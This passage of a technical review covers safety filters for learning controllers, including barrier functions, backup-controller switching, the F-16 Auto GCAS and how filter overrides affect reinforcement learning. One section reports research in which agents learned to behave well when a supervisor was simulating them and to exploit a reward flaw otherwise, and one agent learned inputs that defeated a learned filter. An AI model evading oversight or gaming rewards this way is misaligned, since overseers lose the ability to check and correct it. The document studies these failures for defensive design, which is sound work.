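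*FAITH* notes that when no action satisfies the constraint, the least-change problem does not define a least harmful action either. Designers often repair this with a slack variable δ:

minimize ‖u − u*‖² + pδ²  subject to dB/dt ≥ −κB − δ and δ ≥ 0,

where p is the price of breaking the condition. The program then always has a solution. The review objects that slack turns a strict limit into a violation with a price, that designers have no principled way to set the price, and that slack can hide errors in the model.

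The relaxed program can also break the condition when a safe command exists. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, with κ = 0.5, an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² satisfies the strict condition. With p = 1, however, the relaxed program chooses 2.35 m/s² and a small violation, because that minimizes its objective. Raising p to 100 brings the answer to 2.498 m/s². For a hard limit, it seems better to solve the strict program first and use slack, or hand over to another controller, only if there is no solution.

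### Envelope protection for a missile

Autenrieb, of the German Aerospace Center, used this construction in 2025 to keep a simulated missile inside its flight envelope. He credits the filter to a 2014 paper by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada on adaptive cruise control. His controller is conventional and involves no learning agent, but the filter would treat an agent's commands in the same way.

The missile's fins change its pitch rate, and the pitch rate changes its angle of attack α. Autenrieb therefore applies the barrier condition twice. For the upper limit α_max, the filter requires

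−α̈ − (γ₁ + γ₂)α̇ + γ₁γ₂(α_max − α) ≥ 0,

where one dot marks the rate of change of α and two dots mark its acceleration. A matching inequality protects the lower limit. The filter finds the fin angle closest to the controller's command that satisfies both, stays within the fin's range and turns the fin no faster than 90 degrees per second. The two inequalities could conflict in principle. In practice α approaches one limit at a time, so usually only one of them matters.

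Autenrieb chose γ₁ and γ₂ by simulation. With a command of 20 degrees and a limit of 15, the limit held for every pair he tried. With (3, 5), the fin reached its maximum rate at one point, which would leave no margin, so he chose (2, 1).

He then compared the filter with the older method of clipping the command, using a limit of 10 degrees and a command of 15. With a fast controller, the missile overshot the clipped command and briefly broke the limit. A slow controller kept it within the limit but made it respond sluggishly even where there was no danger. The filter let him keep the fast controller without breaking the limit. It also kept the missile within the envelope over a 150-second run in which the speed rose from 100 to 1,500 m/s and the command repeatedly exceeded the envelope.

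All these runs used the same equations for the filter and the missile. The plain filter failed to keep the missile within the limit when Autenrieb added constant disturbances to the missile's motion, and again when he reduced three aerodynamic coefficients by 40%, 30% and 10%. He then added a term that acts only when B is negative and drives the state back towards the safe set. With this term, the missile still broke the limit in both tests but then returned within it.

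The added term makes the filter more robust but does not restore the guarantee. To restore it, a designer has to include the disturbance in the barrier condition, assuming the worst case as reachability analysis does, and accept a smaller safe set.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* that a filter placed between the controller and the fins may also change the dynamics of the controlled aircraft and weaken the robustness that engineers had established for the controller alone. They propose a filter that includes the controller in its model and leaves the control law unmodified, which should make the filter easier to add to existing aircraft.

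### A safety layer learned from data

According to the review, the least-change filter is a dominant template in work that combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning. The filter's main weakness is that somebody has to supply the machine's equations. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by learning the one part of the dynamics that the filter needs.

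Their method tracks a measured quantity y, such as the temperature in a data centre, that must stay below y_max. They predict its next value as

y′ ≈ y + g(s)·u,

where g(s) lists how strongly each control affects y in state s. A small neural network learns g from recorded steps. Because the prediction is linear in u, the nearest safe command has a simple formula. If the proposed command would take y over the limit, the safety layer computes

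λ = (y + g·u* − y_max)/(g·g)

and sends u = u* − λg to the machine. If the prediction is within the limit, λ is zero.

Suppose the temperature is 78 degrees, the limit is 80, and one unit of the first control adds 3 degrees while one unit of the second adds 1. The agent proposes one unit of each, which gives a predicted 82 degrees. The excess is 2 and g·g is 10, so λ = 0.2. The corrected command is 0.4 units of the first control and 0.8 of the second, which gives exactly 80 degrees. The first control is reduced more because it has the larger effect on temperature.

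Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent steered a ball towards a moving target, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or an arena. They trained each g on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained the agent with ten random seeds per task. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and counted violations.

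With the safety layer, the agent never violated a constraint in any task, with any seed. It also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only agent that learned to reach the target reliably. Dalal and colleagues compared this with penalising the agent for coming near a wall, and tried six widths for the penalty zone. Every width led to violations in a significant share of episodes, and in the spaceship tasks the penalty lowered the rewards.

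The zero needs qualifying because the random episodes that supplied the training data could themselves end in a violation. On a real machine, a cautious controller would have to step in during that phase, and Dalal and colleagues assume one exists, as it often does in industry. They also tightened the limits. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1, but the layer started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the corridor, which was 1 unit wide, it started correcting 0.05 units from each wall.

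The tightening compensates for the layer checking only one step ahead. The tightening is enough for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, and for a spaceship that can stop within a few steps. An aircraft that needs 40 metres to pull up would need a margin of 40 metres, and a larger one at higher speeds. The barrier function provides such a margin automatically.

The linear model also has no term for changes that happen whatever the agent does, so it predicts that y stays the same when u = 0. An aircraft descending at 20 m/s with zero acceleration loses 2 metres in a tenth of a second, which the model cannot predict for any choice of g. The term −v in the barrier condition accounts for this change.

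An error in g makes the correction wrong. If the first control in the temperature example really adds 4 degrees per unit, the corrected command produces 80.4 degrees. If g has the wrong sign for a control, the layer moves that control the wrong way. Dalal and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong models. They did find that when they collected data by holding one random action throughout each episode, the model fitted its data more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. Variety in the actions mattered more than a low average error, probably because the layer depends on how y responds when the action changes.

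The formula also relies on at most one limit requiring a correction at a time. If several do, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. Suppose the agent proposes one unit of each of two controls, and the limits allow 0.4 of the first and 0.5 of the second. The layer reduces the first control to 0.4 but leaves the second at 1, twice what is allowed. A general quadratic program would return 0.4 and 0.5. Correcting for only one limit caused no trouble in the four tasks, even in corners. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging two limits into one, for example by tracking the distance to the nearer wall, but leave larger combinations to future work. The general program is the better choice for an aircraft, where limits on load, angle of attack and height can all matter in a single manoeuvre.

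### Filters that an agent can be trained through

Dalal and colleagues' formula is differentiable almost everywhere, so one can calculate how a small change in the proposed command alters the corrected one. Neural network training depends on such calculations, so designers can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and train the two together. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* does this with barrier functions, and in each of its examples the barrier values stayed positive along the simulated trajectories. The review lists the stability of such training and the computation it requires as open problems.

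Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, combine the idea with a learned measure of safety. Their machine is a simulated four-legged robot that must not fall. Nobody can easily write a barrier function for that, because a stumble may lead to a fall many steps later. Five neural networks therefore learn to predict whether the robot will stay up for a set number of further steps, and the filter uses a pessimistic average of their predictions in place of B. It approximates the effect of a small change in the command as linear, which again reduces the condition to a single inequality, n·u ≥ b. The corrected command is

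u = u* + n(b − n·u*)/(n·n + σ²/p)

whenever the proposal falls short. Here σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and p is again the price of slack.

Without the term σ²/p, this would be the same kind of correction as in the 2018 layer. With it, the filter closes only part of the shortfall, and a smaller part the more the networks' predictions differ. Ju and colleagues set p to 1,000, so the term has little effect unless the command has very little influence on safety, in which case it prevents huge corrections. The term is still unsuited to a hard limit, because it weakens the correction most where the predictions are least certain.

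The agent was trained on flat ground and tested with noisy commands, sudden pushes and uneven terrain. It completed more episodes than either an ordinary agent trained under varied conditions or an agent with a filter based on a neural barrier function. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the networks were harder to train and the filter became too cautious. On flat ground, the networks detected an approaching fall about 30 steps in advance, compared with 12 for a predictor modelled on an earlier system, SafeFall. But they classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. A filter with these error rates is useful for a robot that can get up again, but the rates are far too high for keeping an aircraft above a minimum altitude.

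Ju and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting the effect of a command. One version of the filter used the simulator's standard equations of motion, and the other learned from experience. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the equations no longer matched the robot's motion. In one run they predicted a sharp drop in safety, to about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is safe, while the true value stayed close to 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections. Overestimating safety would instead have hidden a real fall. The learned version handled pushes and new terrain better, but the version with the equations did better when the commands themselves were very noisy.

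## Handing control to a backup controller

A least-change filter corrects the agent's commands one at a time. Engineers can instead leave the commands alone until the last safe moment, then hand control of the machine to a backup controller. Before each action, a monitor predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup took over right after. The action goes ahead only if the backup could still keep the machine safe. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still do so.

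If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, it never becomes unrecoverable, because each step either leads to another such state or hands control to the backup. The monitor only has to predict the effect of the agent's next action and how the backup would behave afterwards. It doesn't need to predict the agent's later actions or model how the agent chooses them.

### A safety function for a gas turbine

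Hans and colleagues brought this design to reinforcement learning in 2008, using their simulated gas turbine. Their safety function estimated, for each state and action, the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took that action and then handed control to the backup policy. A reward below −1 counted as damage, so the agent could take an action only if the estimate was −1 or higher.

One of their backup policies represented the simple controller that many plants already have. It raises the fuel level when the level is 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise. If an action would lead to the unrecoverable state with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the lowest reward under this backup is about −2.8, so the agent must not take that action. If the humming were at 0.5 instead, the lowest reward would be about 0.06, and the agent could take the action.

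These figures come from the turbine's equations, which the agent did not have. The agent recorded the lowest reward that followed when the backup ran and fitted a curve to these records, so its estimate for an untried action was an extrapolation. Hans and colleagues therefore made it explore in levels. The starting state has level 0, and a state first reached through an exploratory action is one level above the state before it. The agent tries every apparently safe action at one level before moving to the next.

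If a plant has no trustworthy controller, the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded operation. Instead of the sum of future rewards, this policy maximizes the lowest reward still to come:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min{r, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

Hans and colleagues compute the safety function with essentially the step-by-step formula of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, using the reward in place of the safety margin. The turbine suffered no damage in either of the two reported experiments, one with a simple backup controller and one with a learned one. These results are encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because a fitted safety function can be wrong, and Hans and colleagues left estimating its error to future work. A designer who knows the dynamics can instead simulate the backup directly.

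### When to switch

An aircraft descending at 20 m/s that can pull up at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop its descent. A monitor that switches at exactly 40 metres is too late if anything delays the backup. If the backup takes effect half a second after the monitor triggers it, and the agent accelerates downwards at 5 m/s² until then, the aircraft falls 10.625 metres during the delay and is then descending at 22.5 m/s. The pull-up takes another 50.625 metres, for a total of 61.25 metres.

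In general, if the delay is τ and the agent accelerates downwards at d during it, the height needed is

vτ + ½dτ² + (v + dτ)²/(2a).

| What the agent does during the delay | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls up at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Holds its descent at 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| Accelerates downwards at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 61.25 m | 85 m |

The interval between decisions also adds a delay, because the backup cannot act until the agent's current action ends. At ten decisions a second, the aircraft therefore needs about 44 metres if the agent pushes down, 42 if it holds its descent and 40 if it pulls up.

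A designer who allowed for this interval but overlooked the half-second delay would set the switch at 44 metres for an agent that pushes down. The backup would then start at 33 metres, and the aircraft would go through the floor at about 13 m/s even if the backup controller worked perfectly. If the agent's behaviour during the delay is unknown, the designer has to assume the worst command it could give, which here requires switching at 61.25 metres, or higher if the delay is longer.

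### The simplex architecture and run time assurance

Control engineers call this arrangement the simplex architecture. A primary controller, which has not been fully verified, operates the machine and is designed for performance. It runs alongside a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic that switches between the two controllers. Aerospace engineers call the wider practice run time assurance, which also covers filters that make smooth corrections, such as control barrier functions.

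Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that designers in commercial aviation must show that their safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. No one can show this for a large neural network by testing it. A simplex design separates safety from performance, so designers verify the monitor, the decision logic and usually the backup instead of the primary controller. What they must verify stays the same when the primary controller changes, which suits a learning agent whose policy may change after every flight.

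The monitor can use a boundary that the designer worked out beforehand, such as h ≥ v²/(2a). For complicated machines, it more often simulates the backup during operation. The simulation has to end, so the monitor checks that the machine breaks no limit for T seconds and ends in a backup set. This is a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, the set could be standing still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its backup set might consist of circles it can fly without hitting anything.

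In the height example, the backup set could be level flight above the floor. A pull-up from 20 m/s takes four seconds. If the monitor simulates only three seconds, the aircraft is still descending at 5 m/s when the simulation ends, so the monitor rejects the state at any height. The designer could simulate for longer, but predictions become less accurate further ahead. The designer could instead enlarge the backup set to include descents of up to 5 m/s at heights of at least 2.5 metres, from which the aircraft can certainly recover. A three-second simulation would then be enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between work done in advance and work done in flight.

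The decision logic also needs a rule for giving control back. An unlatched system gives it back as soon as the condition that triggered the monitor no longer holds. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, for example that the aircraft is on a course free of obstacles or that a person has investigated the problem.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

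The best-known system of this kind in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it to protect human pilots, rather than learning agents, from controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

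The system uses navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to project the path of a recovery manoeuvre, then compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, adding safety buffers. If the two meet, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. The manoeuvre is the same every time, which makes it easier to verify in advance. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked it because it matched their own training.

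In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had good reason to worry about nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot has the situation under control. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them unprotected.

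To find out what pilots would accept, a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety and the timing of the recovery. The designers measured timing by how many seconds remained before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They concluded that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds remaining would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the 2016 dive, which averaged more than 900 feet per second, 1.5 seconds corresponded to over 1,350 feet.

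AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground-collision accidents. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count available, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated. The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

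This record shows that switching to a simple backup can work on a fast aircraft, but the result doesn't transfer directly to a learning agent. Auto GCAS does not activate when the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is too high, or a supporting subsystem has failed. Trained pilots rarely enter such conditions, but an agent exploring at random might do so within minutes. An agent would also reach the switching boundary far more often than a pilot, so rare faults in the switch would matter more. On the other hand, an agent won't turn the system off out of annoyance, as a pilot might, and its designers can use larger buffers.

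### Learning inside a reachability-based switch

Reachability analysis can supply both the test for when to switch and the backup controller. The test uses the value function W, which shows whether the machine can still be kept safe, and the backup applies the control that achieves W.

A quadrotor with this kind of protection learned to follow a ground vehicle. It had to keep the vehicle in its field of view at all times while it built a model of how the vehicle moved. Its designers knew only bounds on the vehicle's dynamics, so the safety calculation assumed the worst motion within those bounds. If the bounds were right, a mistake by the learning algorithm could make the tracking worse but could not make the quadrotor lose the target.

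Worst-case bounds can leave the system little room to learn. The same researchers extended the method so that the system adjusted its own caution, and they used this version on a quadrotor learning to control its altitude. In the height example, assuming a weaker downdraft reduced the height needed for the pull-up from 200 metres to 50. Data can justify the smaller figure only if they include the worst weather the aircraft will meet.

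### A fresh plan at every step

A fixed manoeuvre such as the F-16's can be the wrong one for the place. In a canyon, a wings-level pull-up may end in the far wall although a turn would have been safe. Some systems choose from a short list, such as the nine manoeuvres of a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft. A predictive safety filter goes further and plans a new backup trajectory at every step. (The algorithm of Mannucci and colleagues at Delft also searches for its own backups.)

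If the agent proposes u*, the filter looks for a sequence of N actions v₀, v₁, …, v_{N−1} that solves

minimize ‖u* − v₀‖²  subject to every predicted state and action staying within the limits, and the last state lying in a terminal set.

The terminal set serves the same purpose as the backup set. The machine carries out only the first action, v₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the filter finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one. For example, if that plan had five actions and the machine has carried out one, the remaining four still lead to the terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the machine. A failed search doesn't endanger the machine as long as the model is right.

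Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, tried to do this with little prior knowledge of the dynamics. They recorded 8,000 steps with a weak but safe controller, which took less than three minutes at 50 steps a second, and used the data to train five neural networks to predict the next state. Each network also predicts a margin of error, which the filter carries forward along the plan. A plan counts as safe only if the margins of all five networks stay inside the limits. The terminal set starts small and grows as the agent collects data, which keeps the agent near states where some data supports the predictions.

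Gronauer and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm with two joints, and a drone with twelve state variables. It led to significantly fewer violations than constrained policy optimization and other methods. Adding a rough physical model reduced violations by about another factor of ten, even though its parameters were 20% off, with none for the pendulum and almost none for the drone.

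The guarantee assumes that the networks capture the machine's true motion, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The search for a plan usually failed in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, for the robot arm, it failed in about 39%. After N failures in a row, where N is the planning horizon, the old plan runs out and the filter turns the hard limits into penalties. Planning is also slow. The computation grows with the cube of N, so doubling the horizon takes eight times as long, and Gronauer and colleagues had to restrict each hidden layer to 20 neurons.

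### Abrupt switching and smooth correction

Suppose an aircraft at 80 metres is descending at 20 m/s and the agent keeps proposing to hold that speed. A switch does nothing for two seconds, until the aircraft reaches 40 metres. The backup then takes over with the full 5 m/s² and needs four seconds to level the aircraft out. A latched system discards 40 of the agent's decisions during that time. The barrier filter with κ = 0.5 begins to correct at 80 metres, and its correction stays just under 4 m/s².

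Until the backup controller takes over, the agent has more freedom than it would under a barrier filter. The backup then replaces all of the agent's controls, including those unrelated to the danger. An agent learning to turn an aircraft has to stop turning while the backup flies, whereas a barrier filter may only need to change the pitch.

An unlatched switch can chatter, passing control back and forth near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. Designers can reduce chatter by requiring a larger margin to return control to the agent than to take it away, or by blending the agent's commands with the backup's as the boundary approaches. Smooth filters avoid the problem, but they need derivatives of the dynamics and more computation. For a new agent's first flights, a latched switch with a simple backup is probably the better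 choice, because engineers can test each part separately. Smooth filters become attractive once the agent spends much of its time near a limit.

### What a poor backup costs

A weak backup makes the permitted region smaller, but the switch is still safe provided that the monitor predicts the backup correctly. If the backup pulls up at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop a descent at 20 m/s, instead of the 40 metres it would need at 5 m/s². The agent can then never learn about descents at that speed between 40 and 80 metres, although the aircraft could recover from them.

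Hans and colleagues saw this in their turbine experiments. The agent explored a smaller area with the learned backup, trained on a teacher's recording of only 324 steps, than with the simple controller. They explain that the weaker backup made actions look unsafe unnecessarily early. The two experiments also differed in how the agent planned its route to unexplored states, so the backup may not account for the whole difference. The smaller area did no harm with one learning method, which produced a policy with an average reward of 1.166, equal to the best possible, from the data of either experiment. With another method, the averages were 1.164 and 1.132.

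Even a strong backup can restrict the agent unnecessarily. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. It shows that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, and identifies a common source of excess caution. The filters often test whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed rather than whether the agent's own policy would remain safe. A filter may therefore take control from an agent that is already turning out of the canyon, because the backup would have to pull up before the wall. This is hard to avoid with an untrained agent, since nobody can rely on what it will do next.

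### Learning a better backup

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, addresses this problem by training the backup before the agent. The backup combines a simple controller with a neural network. The controller provably keeps the machine inside a small base set near a steady state, such as hovering. When the machine is outside that set, the network steers it towards the set. The network receives a reward of β^N for arriving safely after N steps, with β between 0 and 1, and nothing if it breaks a limit on the way, so it learns to arrive safely and as quickly as possible.

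During operation, the filter simulates the backup from the current state and measures the safety margin at points along the predicted path, as well as the margin inside the base set at the end. It then solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the agent's proposal for which none of these margins shrinks too fast. This method, called the backup control barrier function, combines the lookahead of a switch with the smooth correction of a barrier. The backup's own command always satisfies the conditions, so the quadratic program always has a solution within the actuators' limits. The safety guarantee doesn't require a proof that the backup network is good, though a badly trained network makes the permitted region smaller.

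The method's developers tested it in two simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 1,000 test episodes per run. In both, the agent's target path was designed to leave the permitted region. A wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane, but its target path swung out to 2.5 metres. A quadrotor with ten state variables had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling, but its target path was a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres.

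| | Hand-designed backup | Learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: share of tested states from which the backup recovers | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle: typical sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: share of relevant states from which the backup recovers | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: the same share near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: typical position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |
| Episodes without a violation, both tasks | 100% | 100% |

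The better backup improved the agent's performance but did not change its safety. Model predictive shielding also kept the quadrotor mostly safe, but the vehicle broke a limit in 2.2% of episodes and had a typical position error of 1.99 metres. A heavily penalised agent with no filter crossed the ceiling in about 0.1% of episodes. In a separate test with a longer backup horizon, the learned backup could recover the vehicle from 98% of the largest possible safe set, measured on one slice of the state space.

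Training the quadrotor's backup took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the agent took almost 13 hours. The finished system needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Adding two walls as limits alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of inequalities but raised the decision time to only 0.82 milliseconds. The approach is therefore practical with ten state variables, whereas a full grid is not.

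The 100% figure follows from the proof as long as the simulated machine follows the filter's equations, so the tests mainly confirm that the software was correct. The proof requires known dynamics without random disturbances, and the method's developers have not yet tried it on hardware. To use it on an aircraft in gusty air, a designer would have to simulate a range of backup paths instead of one, which would shrink the permitted region.

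## What the agent learns when its actions are overridden

When a safety filter intervenes, the machine carries out a different action from the one the agent proposed. This protects the machine but complicates learning, because a learning algorithm works from records that each hold a state, one action, a reward and the next state. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 m/s, the agent proposes to hold that speed, and a backup controller pulls up instead. If the aircraft earns a reward for levelling out, the designer has to decide whether to credit the proposal or the pull-up, and whether to subtract a penalty for the intervention.

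### What to write in the record

The right choice depends on how the agent learns. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, then make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Each recorded action a in state s changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where A, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. On average these changes improve the policy, but only if the policy itself chose the recorded actions.

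Recording the proposal meets this condition. The filter then counts as part of the environment, like the wind, and the agent learns what happens when it proposes an action with the filter present. But a dangerous proposal and a safe one can lead to the same pull-up and reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one.

Recording the executed action breaks the condition. Suppose the agent proposes to hold its descent 90% of the time and to pull up 10% of the time, and the filter changes every proposal to hold into a pull-up. The outcome is always the same, say 1 point below expectation, so a correct method should leave the policy unchanged. The updates cancel out on average if the record contains the proposals. But if it contains the executed actions, every entry is a pull-up with a worse outcome than expected, so the algorithm makes pulling up less likely, even though pulling up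 saved the aircraft.

With continuous commands, the error can also be very large. If the policy draws its command u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a recorded command shifts the mean in proportion to (u − μ)/σ². With σ = 0.5, this factor is 2 for an ordinary proposal 0.5 units from the mean and 20 for a correction 5 units away.

Other methods, such as Q-learning, learn from stored experience, which can come from any earlier policy. They estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Recording the executed action is sound for these methods because that action led to the recorded reward and next state, but the stored data then contain nothing about the blocked action. Recording the proposed action instead makes Q(s, a) the value of proposing a, so a blocked action gets the value of the action that replaces it.

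In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that Q-learning on the executed actions converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. If the same algorithm is trained on the actions the agent chose before modification, it learns to take the interventions into account. The convergence proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A hard filter never allows this, though a supervisor who intervenes only some of the time may.

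Taking interventions into account can be undesirable, because the agent may learn to evade them. Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which a supervisor simulates the agent's policy on a harmless copy of a task, and aborts the real task if the policy exploits a flaw in the copy's reward. Q-learning agents ignored the supervisor, which caught them every time. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, produced agents that behaved well in the copy and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt also describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. An agent that accounts for interventions has an incentive to find gaps in a filter, though a filter computed from correct equations has no such gaps.

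### Penalties for interventions

The designer can also deduct a penalty p from the reward each time the filter overrides an action. Proposing an unsafe action then earns p less than proposing the filter's safe substitute directly, so the agent has a reason to propose safe actions itself. The training record must pair the penalty with the proposed action. If it pairs the penalty with the executed action, the agent learns that the safe substitute, such as pulling up, is bad.

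The penalty can also discourage useful behaviour. If flying close to a limit earns 3 extra points but triggers five interventions that each deduct 1 point, the agent will stay away from the limit even though the filter makes the flight safe. Still, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that a penalty improved training on both its tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. Of the three ways it enforced safety (replacing unsafe actions, moving them to the nearest safe one and masking them), replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms.

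A neural network uses the same internal features in many states, which creates a subtler problem. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), when an agent learns to avoid an invalid action in the states it visits, the change spreads through these features and suppresses the action in unvisited states where it is valid. For example, an agent that learns not to pull up hard at low airspeed may also become less likely to do so at high airspeed, where a hard pull-up might be the only way to avoid hitting the ground.

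An action mask avoids the need for overrides, because the agent never proposes a forbidden action. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual implementation, which adds a large negative number to the score of each forbidden action before converting the scores to probabilities. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and learning makes practically no change to its score. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the resulting update is still a valid policy gradient. It also reports that masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas agents that were penalized for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

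### Values based on permitted actions

Methods that estimate values need a further change, in the formula that passes value from one state back to the one before. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The maximum is there because the agent is expected to take its best action in s′. If the filter blocks that action, the agent cannot take it, and the value of s′ is only that of the best action the filter permits. The correct target is therefore

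r + γ · max over permitted a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the best permitted action in s′ has a value of 4. A blocked action that the agent has never tried still has a value of 10, perhaps because the designer set all the initial values high or because a neural network generalized from states where the action is harmless. The unrestricted target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the restricted target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

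In ordinary Q-learning such an error corrects itself, because the high value leads the agent to try the action and the result brings the value down. Here the filter prevents the trial, so the value stays at 10 forever. The error also spreads to earlier steps. If the step before also earns 1, its target is 10 instead of 5.14, so the error shrinks by only a tenth with each step back. Since the filter blocks actions mainly near the limits, the false values draw the agent towards the states where it has least room to manoeuvre.

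Rastgoftar uses the restricted target for his simulated hypersonic vehicle for this reason. To avoid jerky control, his agent is biased toward commands close to its previous one, but the value update considers every permitted action. Otherwise the values would reflect that bias instead of what the vehicle can safely do. Continuous commands can't be listed and restricted in this way, but the designer can get a similar effect by passing the policy's next command through the filter before estimating its value.

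### Removing the filter after training

An agent trained with a filter may never learn to act safely without it. In the most thorough test of this, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. They tested every trained agent in 100 episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off. An agent that does much worse with the filter off has come to depend on it.

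The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s, moving in either two or three dimensions. The main limit the filter enforced was a maximum speed that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. An agent that flies exactly at that limit obeys the filter but arrives too fast to dock.

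The docking experiments compared four filters. Two switched to a backup controller, and two changed the agent's action only as much as needed to satisfy barrier conditions. In each pair, one filter used a safe set computed in advance and the other simulated the backup controller during operation. The pendulum experiments used only a switching filter that simulated the backup. The learning algorithms were proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience.

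Hamilton and colleagues also varied what the training records contained. Some agents trained without a filter, and some of these were penalized for breaking the limit. The rest trained with a filter, and their records held either the action the agent proposed, the proposed action with a penalty for each intervention, or the action that was executed. The penalty was 1 point for the pendulum, where a step earned up to 5. In the docking tasks it was 0.001, the same amount the spacecraft earned for moving 8 centimetres closer.

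The table shows how often the PPO agents docked in two dimensions. In each cell, the first figure is with the filter on and the second with it off.

| Training | Switch, set known in advance | Switch, simulated backup | Barrier, set known in advance | Barrier, simulated backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% → 47% | 73% → 27% | 61% → 37% | 49% → 20% |
| No filter, violations penalised | 67% → 68% | 91% → 93% | 68% → 69% | 78% → 76% |
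| Filter, proposal recorded | 85% → 83% | 92% → 34% | 96% → 23% | 96% → 19% |
| Filter, interventions penalised | 88% → 89% | 73% → 46% | 93% → 80% | 95% → 77% |
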